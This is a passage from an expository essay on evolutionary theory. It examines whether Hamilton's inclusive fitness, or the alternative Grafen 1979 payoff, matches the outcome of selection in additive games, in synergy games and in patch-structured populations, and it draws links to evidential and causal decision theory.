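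The weight on the partner's payoff can differ between situations. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), Hamilton concludes that an individual "will seem to value his neighbours' fitness against his own" according to the relatedness that applies in each situation. Suppose half of an agent's meetings have r = 0.8 and half have r = 0.1, with b = 5 and c = 2 as before. A policy that can't distinguish the two kinds of meeting faces an average r of 0.45, so always helping beats never helping by only 0.25 per meeting. A policy that helps only when r = 0.8 beats never helping by 1 per meeting, because it gains 2 in half of its meetings and avoids a loss of 1.5 in the other half.

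Hamilton therefore expected selection to favour organisms that discriminate, and found some support for this in birds. Herring gulls accept strange chicks in the first two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, when chicks begin to wander between nests. Noddies, which nest in trees, don't recognise their own young at any age. He also mentioned cases that don't seem to fit, such as emperor penguins, which are said to be eager to foster another chick after losing their own.

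### Why Hamilton left out the help received

Hamilton's own definition of inclusive fitness differs slightly from the one in the table. He starts with the number of offspring an individual actually has and removes whatever is due to its social environment, including any help it received. He then adds the individual's effects on others, each multiplied by relatedness. In the example, this gives −2 + 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 for helping and 0 for not helping, whatever the partner does.

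Hamilton multiplies an agent's effect on others by r because only that fraction changes which policy spreads. When a helper with r = 0.5 gives 5, half of its help goes, on average, to copies of itself and half to random members of the population. Policies receive the second half in proportion to their shares of the population, so it makes the population grow without changing those shares. He calls this half the diluting effect. The direction of selection depends on the other 2.5 minus the 2 that the helper loses.

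Leaving out help received also makes the calculation much simpler. To work out how much help an agent receives, we have to know who its partners are likely to be, which depends on how common each policy is. A helper in the example receives help worth 2.75 on average when 10 per cent of the population help and 4.75 when 90 per cent do. Its inclusive fitness, in Hamilton's sense, is 0.5 above the baseline in both cases.

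Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, add that an organism can't adjust the help it receives by changing its own behaviour. They want a quantity that organisms could appear designed to maximise, so they count only the effects an organism controls. They also argue that own payoff plus r times the partner's payoff is not inclusive fitness, because it counts some effects twice. When everyone helps, each agent earns 3 but scores 4.5 in the table, because the same help counts in full in the recipient's score and at half weight in the helper's.

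When payoffs are additive, this double counting doesn't change the equilibria. Okasha and Martens point out that subtracting a constant from the column in which the partner helps turns one table into the other. Here the constant is 4, which turns 4.5 and 4 into 0.5 and 0. They use the simpler table because it still makes sense when effects don't add up, whereas Hamilton's definition then requires us to decide which partner caused which effect.

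Hamilton also proved that average inclusive fitness must rise if individuals only ever benefit their neighbours. If individuals can harm their neighbours, gene frequencies still change in the direction that raises average inclusive fitness, but they may overshoot its peak. Lehmann and Rousset stress that we can infer little from this about how many offspring organisms actually have. In the example of the harmful action, average inclusive fitness in Hamilton's sense rises from 0 to 0.4 as the action spreads, while average payoff falls from 0 to −2.

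### Grafen's argument for whole organisms

The matching test above covers a single action between two partners. Many biologists believe more broadly that organisms act as if maximising their inclusive fitness in everything they do. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, tried to prove this. His model allows any number of social actions and recipients, and lets organisms respond to uncertain information. It combines an equation for changes in gene frequency with an optimisation problem, which consists of a set of available strategies and a quantity to maximise. Grafen proves four links between the equation and the optimisation problem.

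In the example with r = 0.5, if everyone helps, each individual is solving the optimisation problem, so Grafen's first result implies that no gene frequency is expected to change and no available mutant would spread. If nobody helps, all individuals do equally well but none does as well as it could. Gene frequencies are still not expected to change, but a mutant that helped would spread. If some help and others don't, each gene's expected change in frequency equals its covariance with inclusive fitness. For a gene for helping, this covariance is 0.5p(1 − p), the rate that the replicator equation gave, apart from a division by average fitness.

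The fourth link goes from selection to behaviour. If gene frequencies are not expected to change and no available mutant would spread, every individual must be solving the optimisation problem. This can require quite sophisticated behaviour. Grafen describes an animal whose payoff is 0.9 from hiding, 1.05 from eating when no predator is near, and 0.84 on average from eating when one is. The animal can hear reeds rustle loudly or quietly, which may indicate whether a predator is near. Its best strategy is to eat unless the chance of a nearby predator, given the sound, is above about 71 per cent. An animal that does this acts as if it knew the correct probabilities and updated them by Bayes' rule, but it could equally well have a reflex that happens to be set at the right volume.

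Grafen's proof relies on strong assumptions. Effects on offspring numbers must add up, and the effect of an action must depend only on the actor, not on how well the recipient can use the help. All individuals must also face the same set of problems when averaged over the situations they might be in. Grafen concedes that additivity is not realistic in general, and *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* calls it unlikely to be the rule in social interactions. According to Levin and Grafen, effects on fertility may often add up, but effects on survival are more likely to multiply. Hamilton thought additivity in his own model was reasonable for gifts but doubtful for most kinds of taking, because the outcome of a contest depends on both sides. Grafen argues in defence that small effects are roughly additive, so a proof for the additive case can support approximations elsewhere.

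The objective also contains r, so it stays fixed only if r does. Okasha and Martens think it is sometimes reasonable to assume this, for instance when organisms' dispersal determines who meets whom and the evolving behaviour doesn't affect dispersal. But suppose agents in the example meet more outsiders as helping spreads, and r drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Then rb − c falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and selection starts to remove the helpers it had favoured. Lehmann and Rousset criticise Grafen on this point. They agree that individuals can look like maximisers when effects are additive, but find his proof unsatisfying because his measure of relatedness depends on the gene frequencies of whichever population he starts with.

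An organism has a single objective only if r is also the same for all its traits. Grafen discusses the hypothetical "green beard" gene, which gives its carriers a visible mark and makes them help strangers who have the mark. Relatedness between such strangers is 1 for that gene and 0 for nearly all the others, so the rest of the genome gains nothing from the help. He doubts that complex adaptations would evolve to support this helping, since they would need the cooperation of many genes. Shared ancestry, by contrast, raises relatedness across most of the genome at once. Even then, r differs for some genes. Two human sisters are related by 1/2 for most genes, but by 3/4 for genes on the X chromosome and 1 for those in the mitochondria.

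Policies that are copied whole avoid this conflict if relatedness comes from meeting copies. An agent that meets a copy half the time has r = 0.5 for every trait. If agents seek out partners that share one behaviour but differ in others, r will vary from trait to trait, as it does with green beards. No single weight on the partner's payoff will then fit every trait.

### A selfish objective that fits equally well

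Even when all the assumptions hold, at least one objective besides the inclusive fitness payoff passes the test. Suppose a player cares only about its own payoff but believes that, with probability r, its partner will do whatever it does. With r = 0.5, helping lowers this player's payoff by 2 but raises its chance of receiving 5 by one half, which is worth 2.5. The advantage of helping is again 0.5, whatever the partner does in the remaining cases. Okasha and Martens show that this objective, the Grafen 1979 payoff, differs from the inclusive fitness payoff only by a constant in one column, so it has the same equilibria for all additive payoffs.

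We therefore can't tell from the survivors' behaviour whether to describe them as caring about their partners or as selfish agents who expect to be matched with others like themselves. A designer who rewarded agents for their partners' payoffs would know which objective they had used, but selection leaves no such record. The two descriptions could still lead to different predictions in a new situation. If a player learned that its partner had already helped and could not reverse that choice, a player who cared about the partner would still have a reason to help, while a selfish one would no longer expect to gain by helping.

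## What changes when effects do not add up?

When payoffs are additive, an agent that cares about its partner behaves exactly like a selfish agent that expects to meet others like itself. These two agents can behave differently when the effect of helping depends on what the partner does. For example, two hunters driving prey towards the same net may catch more than twice as much as one, while two lookouts watching the same patch of sky are little more useful than one.

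To model such cases, Okasha and Martens add one number to the helping game. Helping still costs the helper c and gives its partner b, but when both partners help, each also receives d, the *synergy term*, and so earns b − c + d in total. The synergy term is positive if helping has more effect when both partners do it, and negative if the second partner's help is partly redundant.

### The condition for helping to spread

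In the additive game, helpers earn rb − c more than non-helpers on average. A helper now also receives d whenever its partner helps. Suppose an agent meets a copy of itself with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. If p is the share of helpers, a helper's partner helps with probability r + p(1 − r), so the gap between helpers and non-helpers becomes

(rb − c) + d[r + p(1 − r)].

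Helping spreads when the gap is positive and declines when it is negative. Because the gap now depends on p, selection can favour helping in one population and oppose it in another, even if b, c, d and r are the same in both.

Take b = 5, c = 2 and r = 0.5 as before, with d = −0.8. The gap is then 0.1 − 0.4p. When 10 per cent help, helpers earn 0.06 more than the others, and when 60 per cent help, they earn 0.14 less. The population settles at 25 per cent helpers, where both types earn 0.625. Without the synergy term, the whole population would have ended up helping.

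When b = 3, c = 2, r = 0.5 and d = 1.5, rb is 1.5, which is less than c, so helping would die out if payoffs were additive. With the synergy term, the gap is 0.25 + 0.75p, which is positive for every p. Even very rare helpers spread, because half of their meetings are with copies, where each partner earns 2.5.

If d is 0.75 instead of 1.5 in this second game, the gap is −0.125 + 0.375p, so helping takes over if it starts above one third of the population and disappears if it starts below.

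In general, the outcome depends on helpers' advantage over non-helpers when helpers are very rare and when nearly everyone helps. The advantage is rb − c + rd in the first case and rb − c + d in the second. If both values are positive, helping takes over, and if both are negative, it dies out. If helpers do better only when they are rare, the population settles at a mixture of the two types. If they do better only when they are common, helping takes over only if the share of helpers starts above a tipping point, and dies out if it starts below.

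### What inclusive fitness maximisers would do

The inclusive fitness payoff, a player's own payoff plus r times its partner's, passed the matching test for additive payoffs. In the game with d = −0.8, two helpers earn 2.2 each, so each has an inclusive fitness payoff of 2.2 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 3.3. The full table is:

| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| **Do not help** | 4 | 0 |

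A player with this objective prefers to help only if its partner does not. When both players help with the same probability, the Nash equilibrium is 5/12, or about 42 per cent. There are also equilibria in which exactly one player helps, but they can't describe a population whose members cannot tell which role they have. Selection settles at 25 per cent, so the objective fails the test.

It fails in a different way when b = 3 and d = 1.5. Mutual help is an equilibrium, because helping a helpful partner is worth 3.75 and not helping is worth 2. Mutual non-helping is also an equilibrium, because helping an unhelpful partner is worth −2 + 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 and not helping is worth 0. Yet selection eliminates non-helpers from any population that contains some helpers.

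The objective fails because it gives the synergy term the wrong weight. If the partner helps with probability q, synergy adds (1 + r)qd to the inclusive fitness payoff of helping. The player counts its own d in full and its partner's at weight r. The weight on d in the fitness gap is r + p(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the two weights are 1.5q and 0.5 + 0.5p, which are equal only when half of the population helps.

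The player gives synergy no weight when nobody else helps, although synergy would arise in half of a rare helper's meetings. When everyone helps, the player gives it a weight of 1.5, although a helper receives d only once per meeting. In the game with harmful synergy, the player helps too often because it gives too little weight to the harm when helpers are scarce. If the synergy is beneficial, the player overlooks the benefit that allows helping to spread from a low level.

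No weight on the partner's payoff that depends on relatedness alone can work in both games. A player would have to weight its partner's payoff by about 0.46 to reach 25 per cent in the first game, and by more than 0.67 to make helping the only equilibrium in the second. Since r is 0.5 in both games, a weight based only on relatedness would be the same in both.

### Letting cost and benefit move

Many biologists nevertheless regard Hamilton's rule as exact in games like these, because they define cost and benefit differently. They take the fitness of every individual in the population and fit the equation

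fitness = baseline − C × (1 if it helps) + B × (1 if its partner helps) + error

by least squares, which means choosing the baseline, C and B that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Helping then spreads exactly when rB > C, whatever the payoffs are.

*The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* derives this from the Price equation, which equates the change in a gene's frequency with the covariance between carrying the gene and fitness, divided by average fitness. The straight-line equation may predict individual fitness badly, but fitting it by least squares leaves errors uncorrelated with whether an individual helps, so the errors don't affect whether helping becomes more common.

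For the synergy game, Okasha and Martens find that C = c − s and B = b + s, where

s = d[r + p(1 − r)]/(1 + r).

The regression splits the synergy equally between a lower cost and a higher benefit, and rB − C equals the gap derived above. When b = 3 and d = 1.5, s is 0.5 + 0.5p. As helpers go from very rare to nearly universal, C falls from 1.5 to 1 and B rises from 3.5 to 4. When b = 5 and d = −0.8, C rises over the same range from about 2.27 to 2.53 and B falls from about 4.73 to 4.47. Selection stops at 25 per cent helpers because B is exactly twice C there. In both cases, B and C change with the proportion of helpers even though the effects of each kind of meeting stay the same.

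Replacing b and c with B and C in the inclusive fitness table for additive payoffs turns this rule into an objective that changes with the population, which the matching test does not allow. In the game with d = −0.8, a player with that objective would gain 0.06 by helping when 10 per cent of the population help, and lose 0.06 by helping when 40 per cent do, whatever its own partner did.

Even this changing goal would not explain why selection stops at 25 per cent helpers. At that point, the player would be indifferent between helping and not helping, so any probability of helping would be an equilibrium.

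### The dispute over the general rule

People who argue about Hamilton's rule often mean different rules. Birch and Okasha (2015) distinguish three versions: a general one that always holds, an approximate one for weak selection, and a special one that depends on further restrictions. If b and c are the numbers in the payoff table, the rule fails in both main examples. In the first, rb exceeds c, but helping stops spreading at a quarter of the population. In the second, helping takes over even though rb is less than c.

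Van Veelen (2018) explains in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that the answer depends on how one defines costs and benefits. If one uses regression, the rule cannot fail. It can fail only under what he calls the counterfactual method, which compares what happens with and without the action.

Okasha and Martens cite a 2011 paper by Gardner, West and Wild as a leading defence of the general version of Hamilton's rule. Defenders of this version see its generality as proof that inclusive fitness theory doesn't rely on restrictive assumptions. Gardner, West and Wild also imagine an individual adjusting her inclusive fitness by changing her behaviour, as if she could maximise it. Okasha and Martens accept that the rule is exact, but the synergy game shows that it doesn't follow that individuals maximise their inclusive fitness.

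In 2013, Allen, Nowak and Wilson pointed out that arguments for inclusive fitness maximisation all assume additive payoffs, and denied that evolution in general maximises inclusive fitness or anything else. Okasha and Martens agree about inclusive fitness but not about "anything else", partly because they count a best response to other players as a form of maximisation. If maximisation requires a quantity that rises until selection stops, Allen, Nowak and Wilson are right about interacting policies in general, as rock-paper-scissors shows. But the policies that survive selection may still maximise a fixed objective.

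*Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025) adds that the regression method yields no new predictions, because one must know how common the trait has become before fitting the equation. It argues that when effects are nonlinear, the fitted values are also of little use for predicting what will happen at other times. In the game with d = 1.5, someone who measured the population at 10 per cent helpers would find C = 1.45 and B = 3.55, giving a gap of 0.325. They could not have predicted from those two values that the gap would be 0.925 at 90 per cent helpers.

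Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes a family of rules instead of a single one. Each rule belongs to a particular model of how behaviour affects fitness. For the synergy game, the rule is

rb + [r + p(1 − r)]d > c,

which is the condition derived above. Van Veelen traces it to the biologist Queller, who suggested it in 1985. In this version, b, c and d stay constant, and only the measures of who meets whom can vary. The ordinary benefit is multiplied by r, and the synergy by the probability that a helper meets another helper.

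Van Veelen's main argument is an analogy. Suppose a biologist leaves partners out of the regression and relates fitness only to whether an individual helps. In the game with d = 1.5, the resulting coefficient is 0.25 + 0.75p. This correctly implies that helping spreads, but it also wrongly suggests that helping benefits the helper, who would have earned more in the same meeting by not helping. Biologists reject such a description of social behaviour because it leaves out the partner. Van Veelen argues that, by the same reasoning, they should reject a regression that leaves out the synergy. He regards coefficients that change with the population as a sign that the model is wrong.

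The journal published van Veelen's first version along with three reviews. One reviewer rejected the whole project, arguing that most biologists consider the standard rule fully general and exact, so there was nothing to improve. In the final version's review file, van Veelen stresses that every rule in his family is exact and always gives the right direction of selection. Exactness therefore can't be a reason to prefer the standard rule. Another reviewer agreed that the first version had already dealt with the objection.

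The second reviewer had a different concern. Users of the regression method say they are only describing a population, not inferring how it works, but the reviewer thought it was a problem when they then call the coefficients costs and benefits and make predictions. This seems right, and reading an objective into the coefficients would be the same mistake.

The remaining reviewer doubted that field biologists could estimate so many extra parameters. Van Veelen replied that current practice is worse. A 2014 review covered 12 studies that explicitly tested Hamilton's rule, and he says all of them tried to test a version that cannot be violated.

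*Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) defends inclusive fitness against Fromhage and Jennions's argument that it can't be applied when payoffs depend on what both partners do. Termites are an extreme case, because in some species a queen can't reproduce without workers. Fromhage and colleagues argued that inclusive fitness would then credit all of her offspring to the workers, which would imply that selection could never favour becoming a queen.

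Wild and West reply by asking what would happen if a queen and a worker swapped roles. A queen who produces f offspring with help would lose f by swapping and gain rf through the worker's offspring. The worker would gain f and lose rf. Being the queen is therefore better whenever r is less than 1. The calculation works because it compares two complete arrangements, so nobody has to decide how much of each offspring is due to the queen and how much to the worker.

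They also give a condition for simultaneous helping under weak selection, which splits d equally between the two partners. Leaving aside its terms for local competition, the condition is r(b + d/2) > c − d/2, with a fixed benefit of b + d/2 and a fixed cost of c − d/2. It holds exactly when the fitness gap is positive with half of the population helping, and it is meant to show whether helpers will be more or less common than non-helpers in the long run. For the two main examples, the gap at that point is −0.1 and 0.625, which correctly puts helpers in the minority in the first and the majority in the second. The condition would still fail as an objective in the first example, because a player who always lost 0.1 by helping would never help.

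### An objective that still fits

In van Veelen's version of the rule, the share of helpers matters only because it affects what a helper's partner does when that partner is not a copy. A player in a game can respond to its partner's behaviour without changing its objective. A fixed objective may therefore be able to give synergy the right weight.

The Grafen 1979 payoff does this. It is r times the payoff a player would get if its partner did the same as the player, plus 1 − r times the payoff it gets given what the partner actually does. With b = 5, d = −0.8 and r = 0.5, helping an unhelpful partner is worth 0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.1. The full table is:

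| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| **Do not help** | 2.5 | 0 |

If the partner helps with probability 0.25, both actions are worth 0.625, so the equilibrium mixture is 25 per cent. When b = 3 and d = 1.5, helping is better by 1 if the partner helps and by 0.25 if it doesn't, so mutual help is the only equilibrium. The objective also gives the right tipping point in the version with d = 0.75:

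| Game (r = 0.5, c = 2) | Result of selection | Equilibria with inclusive fitness payoff | Equilibria with Grafen 1979 payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 5, d = −0.8 | 25% help | 42% | 25% |
| b = 3, d = 1.5 | All help | All, none or 22% | All |
| b = 3, d = 0.75 | All help or none do, with a tipping point at 33% | All, none or 44% | All, none or 33% |

These matches are not coincidences. If the partner helps with probability q, a player with the Grafen 1979 payoff gains

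(rb − c) + d[r + q(1 − r)]

by helping. This is the fitness gap with q in place of p. The player is therefore indifferent exactly where selection stops, and it prefers to help exactly where helping would spread. Okasha and Martens prove the correspondence for all values of b, c and d when r is less than 1. The objective itself contains only the payoffs and r, so it does not change as the population evolves.

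The two objectives differ in how they use r. To calculate the inclusive fitness payoff, a player takes its partner's action as given, works out what each of them would earn, and applies r to the partner's earnings. If the partner isn't going to help, this calculation includes no synergy between helpers. In the Grafen 1979 payoff, r is the probability that the player and its partner change their actions together, so the calculation includes the synergy that arises when a helper meets a copy.

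With additive payoffs, the equilibria are the same whether we consider two players' changes together or one at a time. If two non-helpers both start to help, each loses c through its own change and gains b through its partner's. With synergy, each also gains d, which neither change would have produced alone.

### What the match depends on

This result covers a simple case. Okasha and Martens assume an infinite population that meets in pairs, actions that affect only the two partners, asexual reproduction in which offspring always have their parent's type, and an r that stays constant as the population evolves. They leave open whether the result extends to several partners, sexual inheritance or populations whose members belong to different classes. For larger groups, one would also have to work out what it means for some partners to be copies and others not.

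The restriction on who is affected can matter a great deal. In Wild and West's model, the population mixes only to a limited degree, so agents tend to have relatives nearby. This raises relatedness, but it also makes relatives compete with each other. In the numerical simulations, less mixing hindered cooperation despite the higher relatedness. An objective that counted only the payoffs within each pair would omit this effect.

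Another assumption is that each agent always takes the same action. Suppose instead that policies can help with some probability and that copies randomise independently. In the game with d = −0.8, a rare policy that helps half of the time would earn 0.725 in the population that had settled at 25 per cent helpers, where everyone else earns 0.625. It does better than a policy that always helps because, when two of its copies meet, both help only a quarter of the time, so the harmful synergy occurs less often.

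The uninvadable policy in this larger set helps with probability 5/12, which is the 42 per cent that inclusive fitness maximisers would choose. The Grafen 1979 payoff gives the same figure if "doing the same" now means following the same random policy instead of taking the same action. So both objectives fit this case, and the difference between 25 and 42 per cent depends on which policies selection can act on.

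When b = 3 and d = 1.5, allowing policies to randomise does not make the inclusive fitness payoff correct in every case. In a population of non-helpers, a rare policy that helps less than two thirds of the time would be selected against, as the inclusive fitness payoff implies, but a policy that always helps would spread. The inclusive fitness payoff is correct for small changes in the probability of helping but can be wrong for large ones. This gives some support to Wild and West, who defend assuming weak selection partly on the grounds that complex cooperation probably did not arise through a single mutation.

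### One's own choice as evidence

The selfish reading of the Grafen 1979 payoff still works with synergy. When 10 per cent of the population help, a helper's partner helps 55 per cent of the time and a non-helper's only 5 per cent, as before. In the game with d = 1.5, helpers then receive an average payoff of 0.475 and non-helpers 0.15. A selfish player that treated its own choice as evidence about its partner's choice would help, because helpers have the higher average payoff.

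This is the approach of evidential decision theory, which Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* defines as the view that an option's merit depends on its evidential connections to possible outcomes. Its main rival, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, considers only how outcomes depend causally on the act. A selfish player who reasoned causally would never help in this game, because whatever its partner did, it would expect to earn more by not helping.

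*Causal decision theory* (Joyce, 2016) presents the standard argument for confessing in a prisoner's dilemma against your twin. Your choice will not affect what your twin does, and whatever your twin does, you will spend less time in jail if you confess. On this argument, confessing is therefore the rational way to minimise your own time in jail.

Selection acts on the average payoffs of whole policies, including the effects of any differences in the partners they meet, so it leads to the behaviour that the evidential reasoner would choose. The causal reasoner is right that a helper that withheld help once, with nothing else about the meeting changed, would earn 0.5 more against a helper and 2 more against a non-helper. But carriers of a policy that always withheld help would meet fewer helpers, and the policy would die out. The evidential reasoner's figures correctly describe the two policies.

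It doesn't follow that evidential decision theory is the right account of rational choice. The survivors don't have to reason at all, and an agent that already knew which policy it was running might learn nothing more about its partner from its own choice. Philosophers also disagree about the theories. Kment thinks that some cases count against each theory and that we need a new account.

The same split appears in how biologists calculate the effects of helping. Martens (2019), in *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, compares inclusive fitness with direct fitness, a mathematically equivalent approach. In the additive game with b = 5 and r = 0.5, both approaches give a gain of 2.5 against the helper's loss of 2. Under inclusive fitness, the gain is half of the 5 that the helper gives its partner. Under direct fitness, the gain is the extra help that the helper receives because its partners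 are more likely to be helpers. Biologists usually treat the two as representations of the same causal process. Martens argues that this is misleading because the causal interpretation of direct fitness is ambiguous. He compares the structure of inclusive fitness theory to that of causal decision theory, and holds that only inclusive fitness separates the causes properly.

Wild and West, like Levin and Grafen, hold that an organism can maximise only what it controls. If control means causal influence, the Grafen 1979 payoff does not seem to meet this requirement, because an agent cannot make its copy help. The inclusive fitness payoff does not fully meet it either, because it counts help received, but an agent does control how much that payoff changes when it alone changes its action. When effects don't add up, calculating that change is not always enough to predict which policies survive.

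One can also build r into the player's preferences instead of its beliefs. The player then gives some weight to what would happen if its partner acted the same way, a partly Kantian concern. It need not believe that its choice influences or predicts what its partner does.

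## Does any objective still fit in groups and under strong selection?

In the synergy game, the Grafen 1979 payoff matched the outcome of selection when agents met in pairs, their actions affected nobody else, and r stayed constant. Many populations don't meet these conditions. Neighbours may live side by side for several generations while their offspring compete for the same places, and how closely the neighbours are related depends on how well their ancestors did. Lehmann and colleagues ask whether the survivors of selection in such a population still behave as if they had an objective.

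### Relatedness on a patch

The model has infinitely many patches with N adults on each. In the main example, a Moran process, one random adult on each patch dies per round. Adults produce many offspring, a fraction m of which migrate to other patches. Native and immigrant offspring then compete for the vacant place on each patch.

Relatedness is the chance that a random neighbour belongs to the same local lineage, meaning that both descend from the same founder on that patch. If all policies have equal fitness,

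r = (1 − m)/(1 − m + Nm).

With two adults per patch and half the offspring migrating, r is 1/3. It falls to 0.09 if there are ten adults per patch and half the offspring still migrate, and rises to 0.82 if there are two adults and only a tenth of the offspring migrate.

The figure of 1/3 comes from following a lineage until it dies out on its patch. With N = 2 and m = 0.5, a lineage that starts with one adult spends an average of 2.67 rounds with one member and 0.67 with two. Counting each member separately in each round gives 2.67 + 2 × 0.67 = 4 member-rounds. The member's neighbour is a relative in 1.33 of these, or one third.

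Now suppose a rare policy gives its carriers twice as many offspring as everyone else. On average, its lineage has one member for 3.33 rounds and two members for 2 rounds. Counting each member once per round gives 7.33 member-rounds, and the member's neighbour is a relative in 4 of them. Relatedness within this lineage is therefore 0.55 instead of 0.33, although m and N have not changed.

Lineage fitness is the average fitness over all these member-rounds, and a member that survives a round counts as one of its own copies. When everyone in a population has the same policy, each member has a fitness of 1 because the number of adults is constant. A rare policy can therefore invade only if its lineage fitness exceeds 1. In the example, a carrier of the policy has a fitness of 1.4 beside a resident and 1.33 beside a relative, because the relative's offspring are stronger competitors. The policy's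 lineage fitness is about 1.36, so it can invade.

This average works as an objective for a gene but not for an individual, because some members of a lineage live beside residents and others beside relatives, and the founder may die before its lineage has grown.

### Two candidates that agree about small changes

Lehmann and colleagues test two objectives for individuals. The first, which corresponds to the inclusive fitness payoff, is an agent's own fitness plus the fitness of each neighbour multiplied by relatedness, r. The second, which corresponds to the Grafen 1979 payoff, is a weighted average of the agent's own fitness when none of its neighbours act as it does, when one does, when two do and so on. Each case is weighted by the probability of having that many relatives among its neighbours. Both objectives use the relatedness that would arise if all policies had equal fitness. Both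 also use fitness instead of payoffs, so they include the effects of competition.

In groups of more than two, r alone does not determine the weights in the second objective. On patches of three adults with a migration rate of 0.25, r is 0.5, and zero, one or two of a lineage member's neighbours are relatives, with probability 1/3 each. If each neighbour were a relative with probability 1/2, independently of the other, r would still be 0.5, but the probabilities would be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Suppose each contributor to a project loses 1, and each of the three adults gains 3.5 if all of them contribute and nothing otherwise. Ignoring competition, a rare policy of contributing gains 3.5/3 − 1, or about 0.17, on average under the first probabilities and loses 0.125 under the second.

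To compare the objectives with selection, Lehmann and colleagues let behaviour vary continuously. On a patch of two, write w₁ for the effect on an agent's fitness of a slight increase in its own behaviour, and w₂ for the effect of a slight increase in its neighbour's. A policy can be uninvadable only if

w₁ + r·w₂ = 0.

This is Hamilton's rule for small changes, and equilibria under both objectives have to satisfy it too. All three calculations therefore pick out the same candidates. But a slope of zero can mark a minimum as well as a maximum. To find out which it is, we need the curvature, which must be negative at a maximum:

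| Quantity | Curvature at the candidate |
|---|---|
| Lineage fitness | w₁₁ + r·w₂₂ + 2r·w₁₂ + 2r′·w₂ |
| Own fitness plus r times the neighbour's | w₁₁ + r·w₂₂ |
| Own fitness if the neighbour does the same with probability r | w₁₁ + r·w₂₂ + 2r·w₁₂ |

w₁₁ and w₂₂ are the curvatures of an agent's fitness in its own behaviour and in its neighbour's. The term w₁₂ measures how the benefit of doing more changes when the neighbour does more. The two behaviours are *strategic substitutes* if w₁₂ is negative, like the two lookouts watching the same patch of sky, and *strategic complements* if it is positive, like the two hunters driving prey towards one net. It is zero when the two behaviours' effects on fitness are additive. The last term in the first row contains r′, the rate at which relatedness within a lineage changes as its members change their behaviour.

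As in the synergy game, the first objective goes wrong because it holds the neighbour's behaviour fixed, and so leaves out w₁₂.

### The worst choice that nothing can invade

The missing term can turn a best choice into a worst one. Suppose agents meet in pairs, r is always 0.5, and partners do not compete afterwards. Each agent chooses an amount from 0 to 2, and an agent that chooses x while its partner chooses y earns

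1.3x − xy + 0.1x².

If everyone chooses 1, everyone earns 0.4. A rare policy that chooses z earns 0.3z + 0.1z² against the residents and 1.3z − 0.9z² against its own copies. It meets residents and copies equally often, so it earns 0.8z − 0.4z² on average. This peaks at z = 1, where it equals the residents' 0.4, so no other fixed amount can invade. An agent that chooses z when its partner chooses 1 has a Grafen 1979 payoff of 0.8z − 0.4z² too, so choosing 1 is an equilibrium for agents with that objective.

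An agent that maximises its own payoff plus half of its partner's would disagree. If its partner chooses 1, the value of choosing z is 0.7 − 0.2z + 0.1z², which is lowest at z = 1:

| Choice (partner chooses 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafen 1979 payoff | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Inclusive fitness payoff | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

When an agent alone moves from 1 to 2, it gains 0.6 and its partner loses 1. If the partner's loss is weighted by one half, the net gain is 0.1. But when two copies both move to 2, each gets −1, which is 1.4 less than before. A policy of choosing 2 gains 0.6 in half of its meetings and loses 1.4 in the other half, when it meets a copy, so it loses 0.4 on average.

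With strategic complements, the error goes the other way. Let the payoff be −0.7x + xy − 0.4x², measured from some baseline. If everyone chooses 1, everyone earns −0.1, and an agent that maximises the inclusive fitness payoff would also choose 1. But a rare policy that always chooses 2 earns −1 against residents and 1 against copies of itself. It spreads because its average payoff is 0, which is higher than the residents' −0.1.

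As in the helping game, the answer depends on which policies selection can act on. Suppose that in the first example policies can randomise, and copies do so independently. A policy that chooses 0 or 2 with equal probability then earns 0.5 on average and invades the population that chooses 1. No other policy can invade this mixture, which is an equilibrium under both objectives.

Lehmann and colleagues find both kinds of error under strong selection in their patch model with two adults. When the number of offspring is proportional to 1 + x − 2xy − 0.01x², one choice is uninvadable at every migration rate, but according to their formulas it is an equilibrium for agents with the first objective only if more than about half of the offspring migrate. When the number is proportional to 1 + x + xy − 0.5x², the candidate is an equilibrium under the first objective, but other policies can invade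 it if fewer than about a fifth migrate.

### When relatedness depends on behaviour

The second objective includes w₁₂ but can still fail, because it omits 2r′·w₂. The policy that doubled its carriers' offspring raised relatedness within its lineage from 0.33 to 0.55, but an agent with the second objective would still use 0.33. This change in relatedness doesn't affect the search for candidates. A small change in behaviour changes relatedness only slightly, and it makes little difference whether a neighbour is a copy or a resident. The product of these two small effects matters only for the curvature.

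If r′·w₂ is positive, a small change in behaviour gives a lineage more copies as neighbours when such neighbours are helpful, or fewer when they are harmful. Invaders then do better than the second objective implies, and an equilibrium may be open to invasion. If the product is negative, every equilibrium is uninvadable, but some uninvadable policies may not be equilibria. (These results assume that there is only one candidate.)

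When the product is zero, the second objective matches selection exactly, however strong selection is. This happens when an agent's fitness depends only on its own behaviour, or when selection doesn't alter relatedness. For example, if siblings interact before they all disperse, a single round of reproduction has already determined how related they are. If all offspring migrate, r is 0 and both objectives reduce to the agent's own fitness. The first objective matches selection exactly only if w₁₂ is also zero, which additive payoffs don't guarantee. Competition for places can make an agent's fitness depend on the ratio of its offspring to everyone else's, so additive effects on payoffs may not be additive in fitness.

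We could repair the second objective by letting its weights depend on the agent's own behaviour, using the relatedness that a lineage with that behaviour would have. The objective would then match selection by construction, because it would equal lineage fitness whenever everyone else used the resident policy. But the agent's goal would have to include the whole demographic history of an imaginary lineage. In the published version of their paper, Lehmann and colleagues consider only conventional objectives, whose weights do not depend on the individual's behaviour. Their negative result is therefore best read as ruling out simple objectives with fixed weights, since a complicated function can always be built to fit.

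The problem is worse if the evolving behaviour is migration itself. Wild and West describe groups of n asexual parents that all die after reproducing. Each offspring leaves its group with probability z, and a fraction μ of those that leave die on the way. Leaving is risky but frees a place for relatives, and selection favours more of it when

r(1 − z)/(1 − μz) > μ.

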